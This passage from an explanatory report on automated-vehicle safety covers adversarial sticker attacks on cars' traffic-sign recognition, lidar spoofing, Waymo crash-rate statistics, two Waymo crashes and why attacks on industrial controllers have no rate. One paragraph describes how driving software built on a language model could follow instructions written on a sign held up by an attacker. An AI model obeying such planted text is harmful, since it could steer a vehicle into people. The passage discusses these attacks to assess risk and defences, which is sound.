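*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested more cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands, which they do not identify, but they give a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

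The researchers rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs, including the one from the sticker study. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available networks and hoped they would also work on the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, with one car recognising both. The researchers tested each of these five pairings of car and sign with six sets of stickers, making 30 combinations, and drove past each sign three times.

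Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and the other two succeeded every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar networks. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, had once fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four.

The 6.67% average understates the risk for one of the four cars. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same model, which missed the sign with two of the six sets of stickers. No attack worked on the other three cars. The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and they measured only whether the car displayed the sign to the driver. The attacks could work more or less often at normal speed or in rain.

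### Remembering a sign

Wang and colleagues found one possible reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign and its location stored in memory. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

A memory like this makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to fake one. Suppose a sign is in view for five seconds, the car can memorise it during any of those seconds, and an attack has a 50% chance of working in each.

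- To hide a real sign, the attack must work in all five seconds. The probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.
- To make a false sign appear, the attack must work at least once. The probability is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

Wang and colleagues generalised this calculation and applied it to hiding attacks on six research networks. The average success rate was 39.1% when measured per frame, but 12.6% when measured over a whole approach to the sign. One method of creating false signs had a success rate of 64.2% over a whole approach. Earlier studies had mostly averaged over frames, which made hiding a sign look easier than it would be against a car that keeps detected signs in memory.

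The calculation assumes that each second is an independent chance. That is doubtful, because the sticker and the software stay the same. In the road tests, every combination gave the same result on all three runs. If a sticker that works in one second tends to work in the next, hiding a sign is easier than calculated and faking one is harder.

Memory does not fully explain the results on the four cars either. The only car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Differences in the recognition software must have mattered too, perhaps more than the memory. Unfortunately, the study did not test false signs on the production cars, although its own analysis suggests they are the greater danger.

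Cars could check a sign against a map that lists the speed limits and stop signs on each road. Wang and colleagues looked up 13 brands with camera-based sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the system used any source besides the camera. However, maps don't contain the temporary signs that road crews put up. When the sign and map disagree, a car could take the lower speed limit or warn the driver, though a false sign could still slow it down.

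### Lidar and written instructions

Researchers have also deceived or jammed lidar and radar in experiments. An attacker who sends well-timed laser pulses may make a lidar register an object that is not there or miss a real one. Comparing the lidar with a camera can expose the error. Unlike the redesigned MCAS, however, a driverless car in traffic cannot switch itself off when two sensors disagree. It has to keep driving or stop, perhaps for an obstacle that does not exist.

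Driving software that uses a language model could be vulnerable to written instructions. The model can read words in the camera image, which is useful for an unusual road sign, but it might also follow an instruction on a sign held up by an attacker. Writing a sentence takes far less skill than calculating a pattern of stickers. A separate check on the planned movement, such as one that never lets the car drive towards a person, would limit the harm whatever was written on the sign.

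### Has any attack caused a crash?

As of early December 2026, no publicly confirmed crash appears to have resulted from remote hacking of a car or from an adversarial sign or road marking. The Jeep, Tesla and stop-sign cases were all demonstrations by researchers.

The most thorough official search for hacking incidents covered the recalled Fiat Chrysler vehicles. NHTSA opened an inquiry the day after the recall, partly to check whether the remedy worked. It found 30 reports in which owners said hacking had caused, or might have caused, a theft or strange behaviour by the car. Owners submitted 26 of them after the *Wired* article appeared. Most concerned features such as the radio or the air conditioning, but three described engine stalls and one sudden acceleration. When NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2016, it had not confirmed hacking in any of them, and none involved the braking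 or steering effects that Miller and Valasek had demonstrated.

An unconfirmed report of hacking may still be true, since an intruder might leave no trace that an owner or mechanic would recognise. Stickers are easier to investigate because they stay on the sign after a crash, where they can be found if someone checks. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore stronger evidence against sign attacks than against hacking.

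Attackers also have little reason to use an adversarial sticker when they could steal the stop sign, which would endanger human drivers as well. Remote hacking has no such simple substitute. A sticker affects only the cars that pass it, whereas Valasek and Miller estimated that their method could have reached hundreds of thousands of vehicles.

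## How often automated vehicles crash and controllers are attacked

Investigators write case studies when something has gone wrong, so the cases described so far cannot show how often automated systems fail. Measuring that requires a rate, the number of crashes or attacks divided by exposure, such as miles driven. There is now good evidence on ordinary crashes for one company's driverless cars, Waymo's. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and nobody has a usable rate for attacks on industrial controllers.

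### The IIHS comparison with human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the best outside estimate. IIHS, which motor insurers fund, paid for the work. The study uses the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, though most of them were irrelevant.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All records for driverless and supervised test cars | 1,692 |
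| After removing repeat reports of the same incident | 977 |
| After removing incidents off public roads, with the automation off, or that were not really crashes, and two with no usable description | 736 |
| Serious enough that a person might have told the police | 159 |
| Waymo cars among these | 89 |
| Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

Many of the duplicate reports arose because two companies had to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, filed its own report on every Cruise incident. In one of the events that were not really crashes, a parking gate came down on a car.

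In the fourth and most important step, the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had been an ordinary one. They counted doubtful cases as crashes. This step was needed because robotaxi companies had to report even the slightest contact, while human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), leave about half of all crashes unreported, sometimes to avoid higher insurance premiums.

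Waymo's 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles (80 million km), a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

This result depends on the researchers' judgement of which incidents were severe enough to count. Before they sorted the reports by severity, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 incidents they left out. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in only 16% of the discarded incidents. Adding back 16% of Waymo's discarded incidents would still leave its rate about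 44% below the human rate.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. The San Francisco result may understate the difference, because the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. Elsewhere, the comparison may overstate Waymo's advantage, because it appears to have done a larger share of its driving on slow streets. Nearly half of its crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes.

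Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into them 40% less often than into human-driven cars, though chance could explain that difference. There were only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than people.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published their own comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, using mileage supplied by the company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first, from 2024, and Waymo describes a second, covering 56.7 million miles. The reinsurance company Swiss Re has also worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims. Waymo publishes the latest figures on its website, and they run to the end of June 2026.

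| Analysis | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% in police-reported crashes; 80% in injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% in property damage claims; 92% in bodily injury claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | 50 million | 68% in crashes people would report; 81% in injury crashes |
| Waymo, 2025 | 56.7 million | 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians; 96% in injury crashes at junctions |
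| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% in injury crashes; 95% in crashes with serious injuries or deaths |

The agreement among the five studies is encouraging, but they are not independent, because they cover many of the same miles. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's figures for the distance driven, and Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist of good practice for such studies.

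The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco. That is 90% below the 6.71 Waymo estimates for human drivers in the city, but only 47% below IIHS's figure of 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo's estimate includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time. Both adjustments are reasonable. The true reduction is probably between 47% and 90%.

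The choice of benchmark matters less for serious injuries because the reduction is so large. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count that small could be low by chance, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be a reduction of roughly 85%.

Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes partly because some of them are empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also down 82%.

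Waymo says that "at least 841 people" avoided injury because of its cars. This estimate is the difference between the number of injury crashes its cars had and the number expected from its benchmark, assuming at least one injured person per crash, so it has the same uncertainty about San Francisco. The figures also cannot be applied to every road, because Waymo acknowledges that its cities get little snow, and its comparison leaves out motorways.

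Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than humans does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. An average over all crashes can also hide a weakness in an unusual situation, such as the one shown by Waymo's school bus violations.

### Missing miles and changing rules

IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report, but could not calculate a crash rate because NHTSA does not collect mileage under its crash-reporting order. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo's researchers write that only Waymo has released enough data for a rigorous analysis. They have an interest in saying so, but IIHS found the same.

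*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. This comparison can show that a larger share of one group's crashes happen at junctions, but not which group crashes more often.

An incident rate can be misleading when its incidents and miles cover different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from several jurisdictions by 23.4 million miles driven in California alone. The result, 1.67 incidents per million miles, looks close to the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers, about 2.1. The paper advises caution because its incidents also include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report.

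Another easy mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo reports that there were 5.9 million police-reported crashes nationally in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so its rate should be compared with 3.3; using 1.9 instead would make its cars look nearly twice as bad.

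Trends over time are also hard to interpret because NHTSA changed its reporting order on 16 June 2025. The new order requires companies to report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly. Companies must report minor crashes of driverless cars only if property damage exceeds a certain amount, and two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they hold different information. Fewer reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than better driving. Crashes in which an airbag deployed are a more reliable basis for comparison because companies had to report them both before and after the change.

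The new threshold should spare researchers much of the sorting that IIHS did by hand. Teoh and colleagues also want companies to report miles driven by month and place, and they want NHTSA to stop companies from blacking out whole crash descriptions.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe fleet needs an enormous distance to prove itself. Suppose deaths happen independently, at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then

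e^(−λn)

If a fleet's death rate is λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, we can conclude only that its death rate is probably below 3 per 100 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and concluded that no company could prove its cars safe this way before selling them or offering rides.

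Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles after opening to the public. Its total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 in the five metropolitan areas it reports on. At the pace it had earlier reported, more than four million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million within days.

But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. The fleet as a whole does not meet that condition because of a fatal crash in Dallas in August. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) warns that the bell-curve formulas often used for such estimates are inaccurate when there are few crashes. The table extends the same calculation using the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts.

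| Deaths or fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

The right-hand column is probably the fairer comparison for Waymo, because the 1.09 figure counts people killed on all roads, including motorways, which have few deaths per mile. IIHS's data for city streets give about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant if Waymo had been in one, but would fall just short of significance if it had been in two.

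These distances are only enough to show that a rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and kill about 96 people before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%.

The human death rate used for comparison also changes. Waymo's researchers put it at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Traffic deaths fell by 2.5% in the first half of 2026 even though people drove more, according to Automotive Fleet's *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Decline 2.5% in First Half of 2026* (2026). As human drivers become safer, a robotaxi fleet must drive more miles to show that it is safer than they are.

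Waymo also keeps changing its software. At four million miles a week, a version that stays in use for two months covers about 35 million miles. If there were no deaths in those miles, the data would show only that the version's death rate was below about 8.6 per 100 million miles, a limit roughly eight times Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. Road data from many versions can build confidence in Waymo's development process, but the newest version will not have driven enough miles for a precise estimate of its death rate.

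### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and quickly crossed the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

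Waymo said its car braked to about 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the impact at 14 mph would have more than five times as much energy. With hard braking, a driver would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 by starting to brake only about a quarter of a second later than the software, which is a plausible delay even for an attentive person.

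The estimate is weaker on what happened before the girl appeared, because it assumes the human was also driving at 17 mph. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Waymo's car braked from 17 to 6 mph, which cut the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. A car doing 15 mph could have stopped in the same distance, because 15² is 225. The human in Waymo's model brakes from 17 to 14 mph, a cut of 17² − 14² = 93. If that driver had slowed to 10 mph beside the queue, the impact would have been at less than 3 mph, or there would have been none.

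A careful parent who knew the school might well have slowed that much, but many other drivers would have been going the full 25 mph and, by the same calculation, would have hit her at 23 mph or more. Waymo's estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that its software reacted quickly, but it does not settle whether the car should already have been going more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation into that on 28 January, noting the other children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

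The collision counts as one pedestrian injury in a crash rate, whether a human driver would have done better or worse. If a person had been driving, it might not have counted, because the girl did not need an ambulance and the driver and a parent could have agreed not to report it to the police.

### The death in Dallas

Late on 7 August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had stepped into Maple Avenue in Dallas and threw him against an empty Waymo car in the opposite lane. He died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the details that Waymo and the police released. The Waymo was doing about 24 mph when it detected the man 150 feet (46 m) ahead, and it slowed in case he crossed into its lane. The SUV, travelling at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, threw him about 30 feet (9 m), and he struck the left rear side of the Waymo, which had slowed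 to 5 mph. The Waymo stopped at once and stayed where it was.

The police said nobody was at fault, although the SUV was going slightly over the speed limit. If Waymo's account is accurate, its car slowed for a pedestrian who was still in another vehicle's path, which Cruise's robotaxi had failed to do in San Francisco in 2023.

This death still belongs in Waymo's total, even though the car was not to blame. The human benchmarks include crashes in which the driver was blameless, so removing such crashes only from Waymo's total would make robotaxis look safer than they are. In the IIHS study, the researchers thought Waymo's driverless car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. Comparing just those 10 with every human crash would raise the reduction from 68% to 95%.

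The death may not appear in Waymo's main comparison anyway, because that comparison, which runs to June, covers Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, but not Dallas. This does not bias the rate as long as Waymo also leaves out the Dallas miles. But anyone who divides the deaths in news reports by Waymo's published mileage may count deaths in cities whose miles are left out.

### Why attacks on controllers have no rate

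CISA counted more than 100 American water systems targeted in July 2026. Nobody knows what share of vulnerable systems that was, because the number with controllers reachable from the internet is unknown. The share would be about 10% if there were 1,000 such systems, but about 1% if there were 10,000. A survey could undercount them, because owners may not know that their pumps have modems.

The number of attacks is uncertain too. A robotaxi records its own collisions, and its owner must by law report them, but an attack on a controller can be mistaken for an ordinary fault, as at Petro Rabigh, or go unnoticed for years. Victims may keep attacks secret to protect their reputation. Better monitoring would uncover more attacks, so the recorded number could rise even if the real number fell. The count also depends on what is defined as an attack, which could be anything from a failed login to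 an intrusion that floods a street.

Even a complete count would be a poor guide to the future. The 3/n rule assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate. Suppose a company has run 100 pump stations for ten years without an attack. That is 1,000 station-years, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3 attacks per 1,000 station-years, or about one attack every three years across the 100 stations. But if a contractor set the same password at all of them, an intruder who learns it can stop every pump in one night.

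Attackers also move to another make of controller when owners secure the first, and they may become more active during a war, as the FBI thought Iranian-affiliated hackers did in 2026. A decade with few attacks may mean either that the defences work or that no capable attacker has yet had a reason to try.

A utility can still count how many of its controllers outsiders can reach and how many have default passwords, and time how long its staff take to get the pumps running by hand. These measurements give a fair idea of how much damage an attack could do, though they don't predict when one will come.

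Robotaxis share part of this problem. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are strong evidence about everyday driving, where one car's crash seldom makes another's more likely, but very weak evidence about someone breaking into the software the whole fleet runs on.
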